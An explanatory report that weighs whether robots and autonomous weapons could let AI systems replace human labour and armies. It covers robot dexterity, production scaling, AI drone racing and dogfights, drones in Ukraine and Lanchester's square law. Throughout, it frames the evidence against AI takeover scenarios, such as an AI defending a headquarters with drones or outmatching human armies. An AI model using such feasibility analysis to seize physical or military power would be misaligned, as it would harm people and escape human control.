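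A government could keep human soldiers around its data centres and weapons as insurance, even if they made its forces slower and more expensive. But on Cotra's assumptions, its army would then be weaker than that of any rival that had dismissed its human soldiers.

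## How capable are robots, and how fast could their numbers grow?

The last stage Cotra describes needs machines that can mine ore, run power plants and fight better than people. The robots on sale in 2026 are far from that. Most weld, lift or carry things in places that engineers have arranged around them. Customers buy humanoids, which are roughly human-shaped robots, mainly for research and publicity. How long this gap lasts depends on whether robots can learn to use their hands in unfamiliar places, and on how quickly factories could produce robots with that skill.

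### From a camera to a motor

A traditional factory robot repeats movements that an engineer has programmed. It may weld the same joint on a car frame thousands of times, but it is useless if the next frame is half a metre to the left. Newer robots respond to what their cameras show. Many of them use a vision-language-action model, which Codesota (2026) describes as a single neural network that takes in camera frames and a written instruction and puts out robot actions. Suppose somebody tells such a robot to put a cup in the sink:

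1. Its cameras photograph the scene.
2. The model combines the pictures with the instruction and produces a set of numbers, such as how far to move the hand in each direction and whether to close the grip.
3. The robot's controller turns those numbers into commands for the motors in each joint.
4. The arm moves a little, the cameras take new pictures and the cycle begins again.

Longer jobs need some planning. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind paired a vision-language-action model with a second model that reasons about the whole job, divides it into steps and can search the web.

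A general-purpose AI in a data centre can already plan and direct a robot's actions too, provided engineers have trained a controller to handle the robot's movements. When Anthropic tested how well AI models could control robots, the models mostly failed if they had to control the joints directly, but they could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a trained controller.

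Engineers often teach robots by demonstration. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's account of the method. A person steers the robot through a task lasting 10 to 30 seconds and repeats it hundreds of times while a computer records the data. The engineers then train a neural network to imitate the recordings. This works well for towels, which can crumple in too many ways to write a rule for each. But the operator can't feel what the robot is touching and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. Holson guesses that the result is accurate to between one and three centimetres. Tesla and the humanoid maker Figure have moved towards filming people doing chores, which is a cheaper way to collect examples but doesn't directly record how hard people squeeze.

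Robots can practise in simulation without breaking anything. Companies teach them to walk by simulating thousands of different terrains. But simulated objects don't behave exactly like real ones, so a robot trained in simulation may fail in the real world. Understanding AI reports that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried to overcome this by varying the simulations, generating 5,704 hours of data, or nearly eight months of continuous activity. They hoped that a robot trained in enough different simulated worlds would cope with the real one.

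Robots can also learn by trial and error, which engineers call reinforcement learning. The software scores each attempt and adjusts the network to make successful movements more likely. This is slow with real robots, because somebody has to put the cup back on the table after every attempt.

### Plenty of chips, too few examples

These methods use little computing. The research organisation Epoch AI found that, as of August 2025, the largest models for robotic manipulation (handling objects) had typically used about 1 per cent as much computing in training as the largest AI models of all kinds. The share spent on robotics itself is even smaller, because many of these models begin as language and image models, and Epoch included the computing used to train those. The largest training run specific to robotics took about 10^23 floating-point operations. Epoch's figure for xAI's model Grok 4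 is 5 × 10^26, about 5,000 times as much.

Many of the strongest robot models come from companies that also train huge language models, so these companies could presumably use more chips if that helped. Epoch concluded that data is a key constraint and that hardware may be another. Language models could learn from the enormous amount of writing already online, but there was no similar collection of data on the forces people apply during physical tasks such as washing dishes.

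The evidence for the data shortage is weaker than the evidence for the 1 per cent figure. Epoch relied on correspondence with robotics experts and their public comments, not on an experiment that gave a model more data and measured the improvement. Epoch also left out many models, including Gemini Robotics, because it couldn't estimate precisely enough how much computing they used.

If the diagnosis is right, progress could speed up suddenly. Companies that found a good source of data could increase training a hundredfold on existing chips. Working robots might be such a source, since each one records what it does. Better chatbots probably won't have the same effect. Michael points out that small language and image models are already good enough to interpret a command and identify an object, so a new frontier model doesn't usually lead directly to a better robot.

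### Fourteen tasks

Epoch also published the most systematic recent survey of what robots can do, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026). For each of 14 tasks, it rates the best available robot of any shape, excluding those that follow a script or have a human operator.

| Rating | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse; inspecting things underwater |
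| In limited real-world use | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Works in the laboratory with serious limits | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Only fragments shown | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

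All the tasks that robots already do outside the laboratory involve moving about or working in a place designed for them. A robot crossing a room can safely be ten centimetres off course, but a robot hand that is ten centimetres off will miss the glass it is reaching for. Warehouse operators control the robot's surroundings, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that picking robots in warehouses succeed more than 99 per cent of the time.

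Examples in the same survey show that a good video proves little about what a robot can do. In an uncut hour-long video, Figure's humanoid sorted packages and, according to the company, handled 95 per cent of them correctly. That is better evidence than a short clip, but the robot was about four times slower than a human worker, and nobody showed it handling new types of package. In the best demonstration of furniture assembly, the robot positioned planks while a person drove all the screws. 1X showed its humanoid Neo watering plants, but a human operator was apparently controlling it.

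Robots succeed less often as the work becomes less uniform. DYNA Robotics reports that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4 per cent success and no human help. Physical Intelligence, which trains general robot models, reports 95 per cent on T-shirts and shorts but 75 per cent on harder items such as jeans. Google DeepMind's robot laced a shoe in 70 per cent of easy attempts and 40 per cent of messy ones. Errors also accumulate over a long job. If a robot does each step correctly 95 per cent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a ten-step job only 60 per cent of the time.

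These are mostly the companies' own figures for tasks they had trained the robots to do. Some evidence suggests that robots can also work in unfamiliar places. Physical Intelligence says that one of its models can fold 50 items it has never seen, in a new home, and that another tidied bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, although it often needed more than one try. In an independent test, evaluators would put an unmodified robot in a building its makers had never seen, give it an unfamiliar job and count every failure. Rivière and Denain reviewed the published evidence but did not run such tests.

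In *The One Nine Thesis*, Rintamaki predicts that by the end of 2026 robots could handle objects at human speed and with at least 90 per cent reliability across general real-world tasks. He concedes that robots had achieved neither when he wrote, and that the tests for measuring their progress are primitive.

In the survey's best-controlled comparison, the Toyota Research Institute tested a model trained broadly and then adjusted for particular tasks against models that had each learned a single task. The broadly trained model matched or beat the specialists on nearly all tasks across 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. This supports Cotra's expectation that robots will learn many physical skills together. But the model still needed adjusting for each task, and a robot facing an emergency at an unfamiliar power station would have to work without that adjustment.

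### The machines that exist

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) reported in September 2026 that a record 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, up 9 per cent on the year before. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, compared with the 542,000 that IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025) gave for 2024. Companies also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots, which work outside manufacturing, in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. Many industrial robots are arms fixed to the floor, so an AI that took control of them could not move them around.

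Humanoid robots are still rare. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots of each type the world made in 2025 and how quickly output had been doubling since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |
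| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | about 3.5 years |

If humanoid output kept growing at the same pace, it would reach about 64,000 robots in 2026. Denain and Rivière warn against relying on this trend. It started from a few hundred machines, and most buyers don't yet expect the robots to do useful work. Four-legged robots are a better guide, because customers buy them for inspection and security.

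Among humanoid robots, Unitree's G1 costs $13,500, Neo $20,000 and Figure's robot $130,000. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, takes $100,000 as a typical cost and assumes that it falls by 20 per cent each time output doubles, as happened with solar energy. A thousandfold increase in output is about ten doublings, which would bring the cost down to about $10,700 ($100,000 × 0.8^10).

Batteries have improved less. According to Rivière and Denain, the best four-legged robots run for two hours, and flying or underwater drones usually last about as long. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on rough ground. A robot guard that has to recharge every two hours is much easier to wait out than a human one, unless another guard can take over while it charges.

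### Are the bodies or the brains to blame?

An AI breakthrough might very quickly make thousands of today's clumsy robots capable if better software is all they need. If their bodies are inadequate, someone would first have to design and build new ones.

Brooks, who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, blames the lack of touch. Neural networks learned to recognise speech, label pictures and write text from huge amounts of data, and robot companies hope to repeat this with videos of hands. He argues that the earlier successes relied on decades of engineering work on how to record sound and images and which parts of them a listener or viewer needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch, so the robots' learning systems lack the data that matters most.

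Brooks's most vivid evidence is an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Each fingertip has about 1,000 pressure receptors, and the whole hand has about 17,000. Brooks thinks profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away, and he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace human manual workers within decades. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the remark in Fortune this February, as investors continued to put billions of dollars into humanoids. Brooks acknowledges that his own company, which makes wheeled warehouse robots, competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.

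But the woman did light the match. She could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles, which gave her far more sensory information than most robots have. Losing the sense that Brooks considers essential made her slow, but a robot's owner can often tolerate that. A machine that works 20 hours a day at a third of human speed does nearly as much as a person working a seven-hour shift.

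More recent results have also weakened his case. Brooks cited Holson's proposed Olympics for humanoids, a list of 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do, to show how far robots had to go. By February 2026, Physical Intelligence had trained robots on several of the tasks, with less than nine hours of recordings for most of them, and reported an average success rate of about 52 per cent. One robot unlocked a door with a key, which Holson called a "crazy hard precision skill" without force sensing. The robot was five times slower than a person, and the company had probably trained it on that lock. These results show that some dexterity is possible without human-like touch, but they are far from showing that a robot can open any door.

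Cotra, who disagreed with Lee, thinks poor cognition is a bigger obstacle for robots than poor bodies, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. One test is to have a person operate the robot remotely. If the operator can do a job that the robot's software can't, the robot's body is good enough for that job. Loki Robotics, which runs cleaning robots in offices and on campuses, says its machines needed remote operators in many unusual situations. This supports Cotra's view, at least for cleaning. Having an operator repair a gearbox through a robot's hands would be a much harder test.

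Lee puts more weight on durability. He says a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week isn't worth buying, however good its software. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* makes a similar point about factories, where humanoids will have to match existing machines on speed, energy use and maintenance costs. Brooks adds that no one has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use.

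Software can make up for some damage. SkildAI has shown a controller that adapts when a motor jams or a limb breaks off. This might let a robot keep working for a while, but a person or machine would still have to replace the limb.

Full-sized humanoids are also dangerous to stand near. They balance by driving their motors hard, so when one falls, its legs can swing with great force. Brooks calculates that doubling a robot's height multiplies its mass, and the energy it needs, by at least eight. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot. This danger is a serious obstacle to selling robots as carers for the elderly, but a much smaller one to using them in factories without people.

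Robots don't need such good hands if their tasks can be redesigned. Lee himself said that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs. An AI building its own factories could design the machines to suit its robots from the start. Brooks's view is therefore strongest for existing homes, mines and power stations, which an AI would depend on at first.

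### Robots that build robots

If engineers solve these problems, the physical economy could begin to expand itself, as the researchers Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025. They call this the "industrial explosion". According to multipliercg's summary in *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, human labour has been the main limit on rapid industrial growth, and machines that could replace most skilled workers would remove that limit. Robots and automated factories would build more of both, and each round would provide more labour for the next.

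In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo described how this might start. He assumes that a company with superintelligent AI buys car factories or partners with their owners, because cars and robots need similar materials and parts. At first it employs millions of people, and the AI watches unskilled workers through their phones and tells them where each part goes. The converted factories make many kinds of robot, including mining and construction machines, which then build more factories.

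Recent car-factory projects make the conversion itself look feasible. Denain and Rivière report that Ford converted a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. A new factory, which would also need the permits Lee mentioned, takes two years or more in most Western countries. In China it can take as little as six to nine months. Robot factories also seem to need about as much floor space as car factories, with an output of roughly 0.09 humanoids per square foot each year compared with 0.1 cars. If the world makes about 90 million vehicles a year:

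- 10 million humanoids ÷ 0.09 per square foot ≈ 110 million square feet
- 90 million vehicles ÷ 0.1 per square foot = 900 million square feet
- 110 million ÷ 900 million ≈ 12 per cent of the space

The humanoid figure comes from one factory's target, which Denain and Rivière reduced by 40 per cent, so this is only a rough guide. But it suggests that the buildings would not be the biggest problem.

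The parts are harder to get. A motor spins fast with little turning force, so each major joint needs a precision gearbox, called a reducer, to convert speed into strength. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. The basic design that Denain and Rivière considered uses six of one type, the planetary reducer. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if all of them went to humanoids. Building 10 million humanoids would take 60 million planetary reducers, or 20 times current output, and a car plant converted to assemble robots would not supply them. More dexterous hands would increase demand, since Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators per hand.

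Reducers don't need the extreme precision of computer chips, so manufacturers could expand production. Denain and Rivière imagined a scenario in which useful robots cause a huge rise in demand at the end of 2027 and people still manage the factories. They thought the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They considered 5 to 10 million plausible if suppliers expanded aggressively, but thought more than 15 million would need unusual luck. In the Second World War, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, despite urgent demand and government money.

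These estimates deliberately leave out superintelligent managers and robots that help to build robots. Kokotajlo expects both to make growth much faster. He thinks a robot economy could in principle double every few weeks, because grass does so with sunlight and water. That argument is about what physics allows, but building robots also depends on suppliers of parts such as gearboxes.

One commenter on *Once robots can do physical jobs* goes further and guesses that output would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. Starting from the 16,000 made in 2025, output would have to double 16 times in a year, or about once every three weeks. It would have to grow at close to the speed of Kokotajlo's grass from the beginning, before most of the new factories existed.

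Lee points out that robots may leave the last few per cent of a job to people, which would also limit an industrial explosion. But if people still had to do 1 per cent of the work, the same number of workers could support up to 100 times as much production before they became the bottleneck, so an economy could grow enormously while still depending on people.

### How long would 100 million robots take?

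A simple calculation shows how much these disagreements matter. Suppose factories make 10,000 robots in the first year, the figure Cotra used for current humanoid production, and double their output every year. In year *n* they make 10,000 × 2^(*n*−1), and the total made by the end of that year is 10,000 × (2^*n* − 1). If no robot ever wears out:

- after 13 years there are about 82 million
- after 14 years there are about 164 million
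- after 17 years there are about 1.3 billion

So the total passes 100 million in year 14 and a billion in year 17. If each robot lasts only a week, as in Lee's example of the worn-out elbow, keeping one job filled takes 52 robots a year. Keeping 100 million robots working then takes 5.2 billion new robots a year, which factories can make by year 20. The table gives the result for other lifetimes.

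| Each robot lasts | 100 million at work in year | Robots used per job each year |
|---|---|---|
| For ever | 14 | 0 |
| 5 years | 14 | 0.2 |
| 1 year | 15 | 1 |
| 1 month | 18 | 12 |
| 1 week | 20 | 52 |

Very poor durability delays the robots by only six years, which seems to favour Cotra, but this result depends entirely on the assumption that output keeps doubling every year. If doubling took two years instead of one, even robots that never wore out wouldn't reach 100 million until year 25. If output stopped growing after year 10, at 5.12 million a year, robots that never wore out would reach 100 million in year 28, but robots that lasted a week would never reach it, because their number would stay at about 98,000.

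Output can keep doubling only if people buy the robots, so growth also depends on how long each robot lasts. A $20,000 robot that works 20 hours a day for five years costs about 55 cents an hour, before electricity and repairs. If it lasts only a week, it costs $143 an hour, and doing the same job for a year takes more than $1 million worth of robots. Hardly anyone would pay that, so output would stop doubling long before year 20.

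Robots that build robots could multiply without customers, but the labour needed to build each one would still limit their growth. A robot working 20 hours a day puts in 140 hours a week. If a new robot takes more than 140 hours of robot labour, including the mining, the parts and its share of the factory, the robots can't double their numbers in a week. A robot that lasts five years works 36,500 hours, and if a new one takes more labour than that, the robots will wear out faster than they can replace themselves.

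## Can autonomous weapons outfight people?

Weapons have an easier job than the robots that might one day build factories. An attack drone doesn't need fingers and only has to work once, which is one reason armies already use drones in enormous numbers while humanoid robots remain rare. But few of these drones are autonomous weapons in the strict sense, which select and attack targets without further human action once somebody has activated them. Most of the drones over Ukraine have a human pilot. The evidence on whether machines can outfight people therefore comes from contests in which software faces a person but nobody gets hurt, and from the war in Ukraine, where machines kill people every day but mostly under human direction.

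### A quarter of a second

Machines react faster than people do. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 people to press a button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen, and they took 0.231 seconds on average. Another study that Woods and colleagues list, of 107,413 people, gave an average of 0.261 seconds, so a quarter of a second is a fair round figure. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe a racing drone called Swift that updates its estimate of its own position and speed 100 times a second, or once every 10 milliseconds. For a drone flying at 40 metres a second (144 kilometres an hour):

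- 40 m/s × 0.25 s = 10 metres in one human reaction time
- 40 m/s × 0.01 s = 0.4 metres in one machine cycle

This comparison is unfair to the human pilot, because 10 milliseconds is only the interval between updates. The drone also needs time to process sensor data and turn it into a command. Kaufmann and colleagues put Swift's delay at 40 milliseconds, against 220 for expert pilots. The pilots' figure comes from *Human-Piloted Drone Racing* (2021), which tracked the eye movements of 21 experienced pilots in a simulator. At 40 metres a second, a drone travels 1.6 metres during Swift's delay and 8.8 metres during a pilot's. Swift still reacts more than five times as fast, which could easily decide whether a drone hits a moving car.

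Pressing a button when a bull's-eye appears is about the simplest decision there is. People and software both take longer to work out whether a man in a doorway is a soldier, and a machine's speed doesn't help if it gets the answer wrong.

### Dogfights in simulation and in the air

The best-known contest was the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, held in August 2020 by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Eight companies entered software that flew a simulated F-16 fighter in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft whose pilots can see each other. The program from Heron Systems, a small Maryland firm, beat the other seven and then defeated an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The pilot flew with a joystick and a virtual-reality headset. The Center for Public Integrity's *machine beats man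 in air combat simulations* reports that he had watched the earlier rounds and tried evasive manoeuvres to counter Heron's aggressive style, but never fired a shot.

The software had a large advantage that it would not have in a war. It received perfect information about both aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*, while a real pilot has to keep finding the enemy against the sky or the ground. The simulation used open-source models of the F-16 and left out other aircraft, long-range missiles and missiles fired from the ground. Dogfights have become rare largely because long-range missiles usually decide the fight before the aircraft get close.

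DARPA and the US Air Force then moved on to a real jet, a modified F-16 called the X-62A, which made 21 test flights under AI control between December 2022 and September 2023. In September 2023 it manoeuvred against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming within about 600 metres of it. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not have to take over during the dogfights. Neither jet fired a weapon, and DARPA did not announce who won. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing let software fly a Gripen fighter in mock long-range fights. The software signalled to the pilot on board when to fire, but he controlled the trigger.

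These flights show that software can fly a fighter hard and close to another aircraft without crashing, which many pilots would once have doubted. But they provide no public evidence that it would beat a good pilot in a real jet. The US Air Force is still buying drone wingmen, which are uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside a fighter with a pilot in it, so a person would still be close to the fighting. *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the two companies won the contracts in June and that six others are competing to write the software.

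### Racing against champions

Drone racing is a better test of flying because the aircraft are real and can hit things. The human racers wear goggles that show the view from the drone's camera, called first-person view, or FPV. Many of Ukraine's attack drones work the same way.

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) described drone-racing software that had beaten three professional pilots and reached 108 kilometres an hour. It relied on a motion-capture system in the arena, which supplied the drone's position almost perfectly. Swift raced without motion capture, using its own camera and motion sensors. Three human champions had a week to practise on the seven-gate course, then flew 25 three-lap races against Swift. Swift won 15 and recorded the fastest time by half a second. It lost eight races by hitting a gate or its opponent and two by being slower.

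Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the task was easier because Swift had a map of the track and its vision system could rely on everything looking as it had in training. They also note that Swift took no account of its opponent, so it flew as fast as it could even when it was comfortably ahead. Swift had not been trained to recover from a crash, whereas the human pilots could crash at full speed and carry on if their drones still worked. Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots* summarises a commentary by the roboticist Guido de Croon, who thought that wind, changing light and other drones would be serious difficulties for existing methods.

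De Croon's group at Delft University of Technology tackled some of those difficulties at a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organisers banned outside tracking systems and allowed each drone one forward-facing camera. The course had 11 gates, with openings 1.5 metres wide, in a hall 100 metres long. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report in *MonoRace* that the Delft drone knocked out three human world champions in a row and completed two laps in under 17 seconds, at up to 100 kilometres an hour.

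The detailed results are less one-sided. The organisers' table gives no finishing time for any of the three champions who raced the Delft drone, so the drone won at least two of those races because its opponent failed to finish. In the final, the table gives no time for the drone either. Two other AI teams lost to human pilots in the quarter-finals after their drones failed to finish. When four AI drones raced together, Delft came third because its software could not avoid collisions. The most reliable version of the software completed 88 per cent of 43 flights, and the faster versions were less reliable.

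A human won the next time, in January 2026, when the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute by five races to four, according to *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), which the institute published. Kim often let the drone lead and waited for it to crash. One of the institute's researchers said that Kim could recover from a fall but her drone could not, and that unfamiliar lighting or turbulence from another drone could make it lose control. In a separate race between four AI drones, only one completed the course.

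An earlier paper from the institute, *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025), found a human pilot slightly ahead when the drone received no position data from outside. The pilot's best lap took 5.04 seconds and the drone's 5.60. Machines and champions are therefore about level at flying a small drone round a course that both know. As recently as 2016, autonomous racers flew at less than one metre a second.

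Some of the machines' failings hardly matter in a weapon, since a drone that explodes on its target doesn't have to recover from a crash. But a racing gate, unlike many targets in war, is in a known place, looks the same every time and isn't hidden. The drones in the hall also didn't have to avoid being shot down.

### What drones have done in Ukraine

Drones now cause most casualties in the war in Ukraine. Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence agency, estimated in January 2026 that they account for 70 to 80 per cent of deaths and injuries on both sides, according to Dagens' *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible*. Ukraine's defence ministry said in October that Ukrainian drones had killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers since the start of the year. The Ukrainian general staff counted 46,230 Russian losses in September, of which drones caused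 32,739, or about 70 per cent, according to the Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026).

The percentages are less reliable than they look. Dagens' *Even Russia now seems to acknowledge* (2026) gives the drones' share for March as 96 per cent. Drones caused nearly 34,000 Russian casualties in both March and September, so the difference in their share comes almost entirely from the other causes. On these figures, artillery, mines, rifles and everything else caused about 1,400 Russian casualties in March and 13,500 in September. A tenfold difference is hard to believe, and the two totals probably count different things. Drones film their own attacks, and the ministry counts hits that it can check on video, whereas a mine leaves no recording. Ukrainian units also have a good reason to document every hit, because confirmed hits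 earn them points that they can exchange for drones and other equipment. Both governments also have reasons to exaggerate the enemy's losses. The Latvian estimate is the safest of these figures because it comes from outside and covers both armies, although Latvia firmly supports Ukraine.

The number of successful drone strikes has risen much faster than the number of casualties. President Zelensky said in a post, quoted in hirado.hu's *Ukrajnai háború* (2026), that drones hit 819,737 Russian targets in 2025. Hodunova's *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (2026) reports that they hit more than a million between January and mid-July 2026. The monthly casualty figures below come from Mediafax's *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* (2026).

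| | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets that Ukrainian drones hit | 105,800 | 200,218 |
| Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones | almost 30,000 | 27,072 |
| Hits per casualty | about 3.5 | about 7.4 |

Casualties did not double along with hits. This must be partly because crews were aiming at things other than soldiers. The ministry's list of targets includes vehicles, command posts, electronic equipment, ground robots and Russian drones. Russian soldiers had probably also become harder to catch in the open.

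Drones have not won the war for either side. Ukrainian officers describe a "kill zone" 20 kilometres deep, in which anything that moves is likely to attract a drone, and a Ukrainian military spokesman said in September that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults. The Latvian agency concluded that drones make the war more dynamic locally but a strategic breakthrough less likely for both armies. In 2025 Russia captured 4,831 square kilometres, or about 0.8 per cent of Ukraine, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Drones have proved very good at stopping people from crossing open ground and much less good at taking and holding a town. An AI with a large stock of them could therefore defend something like the protected headquarters in Karnofsky's story more easily than it could occupy a country, and people could use their own drones to defend themselves against its ground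 forces.

### The people behind the machines

Fighting like this takes an enormous supply of drones. Ukraine's procurement agency signed drone contracts worth $7.5 billion in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. One Ukrainian manufacturer, Grim Tech, claims to deliver up to 350,000 drones a month, according to TechRadar's *US drone company owned by Google's former CEO*. Nobody has confirmed that figure, which would put one firm's output at about a quarter of Denain and Rivière's estimate for the whole world in 2025. The United States is far behind. In its latest competition, the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). Even if every one of those 22,000 drones hit a target, they would last only a little over three days at the rate Ukrainian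 drones hit targets in June.

People are involved at nearly every stage. An FPV crew usually has a pilot, a spotter who finds targets on video from a second drone, and someone who attaches the explosive. Others drive the drones and batteries to the front, repair the radio equipment, and update the software when the enemy changes its jamming.

The most common step towards autonomy is terminal guidance, which takes over for the end of the flight:

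1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target by radio.
2. The pilot marks a vehicle or a position on the screen.
3. Software on the drone keeps that object in the middle of the picture and steers towards it.
4. If jamming or a hill cuts the radio link, the drone carries on and hits the target anyway.

The Neros drone that the Pentagon is buying does this, and the company describes the target as "operator-selected". Because a person chooses the target, the drone is not strictly an autonomous weapon, although it may be impossible to call off the attack in its last few seconds. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that such software could raise the success rate of attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. That gain is much larger than any that racing drones have achieved over human champions, and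 it comes mainly from removing the radio link and only partly from faster reactions.

Ground robots are spreading more slowly. Ukrainian soldiers use them to carry ammunition forward and wounded men back, and sometimes to lay mines or fire a machine gun. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots with no Ukrainian infantry present, though human operators were steering the machines from further back. Units can now spend their points on ground robots, which suggests that they find them useful, but a wheeled robot in the kill zone is as visible to enemy drones as any other vehicle.

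Drones reduce the number of people needed to inflict a given amount of damage. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's unmanned forces, told The Economist that his units make up 2 per cent of the armed forces and cause more than a third of Russian losses. Dagens' *Up to 9 out of 10 Russian soldiers killed* (2026) repeats the claim. If it is right, each of his people causes roughly 25 times as many losses as the average member of the rest of the armed forces. But Brovdi has an interest in reporting a high number, and the comparison favours his units because the other 98 per cent includes cooks, drivers and medics, as well as the infantry who stop Russian soldiers from reaching the drone crews.

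### Are a thousand machines worth three thousand soldiers?

Even if one machine is nine times as effective as a soldier, as a figure like Brovdi's might suggest, a thousand machines often do not equal nine thousand soldiers. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out why during the First World War. He imagined two forces in which everyone can see and shoot at everyone on the other side. The larger force then has two advantages, since it fires more shots and each of its members receives a smaller share of the enemy's fire.

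Let *M* be the number of machines and *S* the number of soldiers, and let *m* and *s* be the rates at which one machine and one soldier put enemies out of action. Each side loses members in proportion to the size of the other:

- d*M*/d*t* = −*sS*
- d*S*/d*t* = −*mM*

Multiplying the first equation by *mM* and the second by *sS* gives the same quantity, −*msMS*, on the right-hand side of both. It follows that *mM*² − *sS*² stays constant throughout the battle, and whichever side has the larger of the two terms at the beginning will have survivors at the end. This is Lanchester's square law, in which fighting strength is effectiveness multiplied by the square of the number. If a soldier's effectiveness is 1 and a machine's is 9:

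- 1,000 machines: 9 × 1,000² = 9 million
- 3,000 soldiers: 1 × 3,000² = 9 million

Under Lanchester's square law, a force outnumbered three to one must be nine times as effective per unit just to be evenly matched. Doubling the number of machines adds as much strength as making each one four times as effective. If the law holds, cheap drones in huge numbers are a better investment than a few highly capable ones, and AI systems with only a few thousand robots would be badly outmatched by the world's armies even if each robot fought very well.

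Under the law, an army also gains by fighting its enemy one part at a time. Suppose the 3,000 soldiers, who would have drawn the battle if they had fought together, arrive in two separate groups of 1,500. After destroying the first group, the machines have a strength of 9 million − 2.25 million = 6.75 million, which means that about 866 of them are left. After they destroy the second group, about 707 are left. Machines that share information instantly might be good at dividing an enemy this way, but any competent general might be too.

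Real fights often break the assumptions. The kill zone in Ukraine, for example, involves a few men at a time trying to cross open ground rather than two crowds firing at each other. If both sides fire blindly into an area, or if the fighting is a series of duels, strength is effectiveness times number, not number squared, and the thousand machines do equal 9,000 soldiers.

One-way attack drones fit the law worst of all, because each attack uses up a drone whether or not anyone shoots back. If 20 per cent of attacks succeed, a thousand drones can hit 200 targets before running out. At 75 per cent, they can hit 750. These weapons are closer to ammunition than to soldiers, because their effect depends on how many hit and how quickly more arrive.

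Lanchester's equations also leave out reinforcements, hiding places and fear. Soldiers usually retreat or surrender long before they are all dead. A machine can't panic, so a machine army might fight on when a human one would give up. But it might also stop all at once if the enemy destroyed its communications or found a flaw that every copy shared.

### Jamming, bad weather and cardboard boxes

Jamming is the limit that Ukrainian and Russian engineers have worked hardest to remove. A strong radio signal on the right frequency cuts the pilot off from the drone, and false satellite signals can send the drone off course. The first round of the Pentagon's drone competition had no jamming and used stationary targets at up to 10 kilometres, according to Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions*. The winning drone, which scored 99.3 points, unrolls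 a fibre-optic cable behind it as it flies. Nobody can jam the cable, but it can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range.

The cable and terminal guidance are both ways to resist jamming. A cable keeps the pilot in control until the moment of impact, while terminal guidance lets software take over when the radio fails. Cables are therefore a proven way for an army to resist jamming and still have a person in charge of each attack, at least over short distances.

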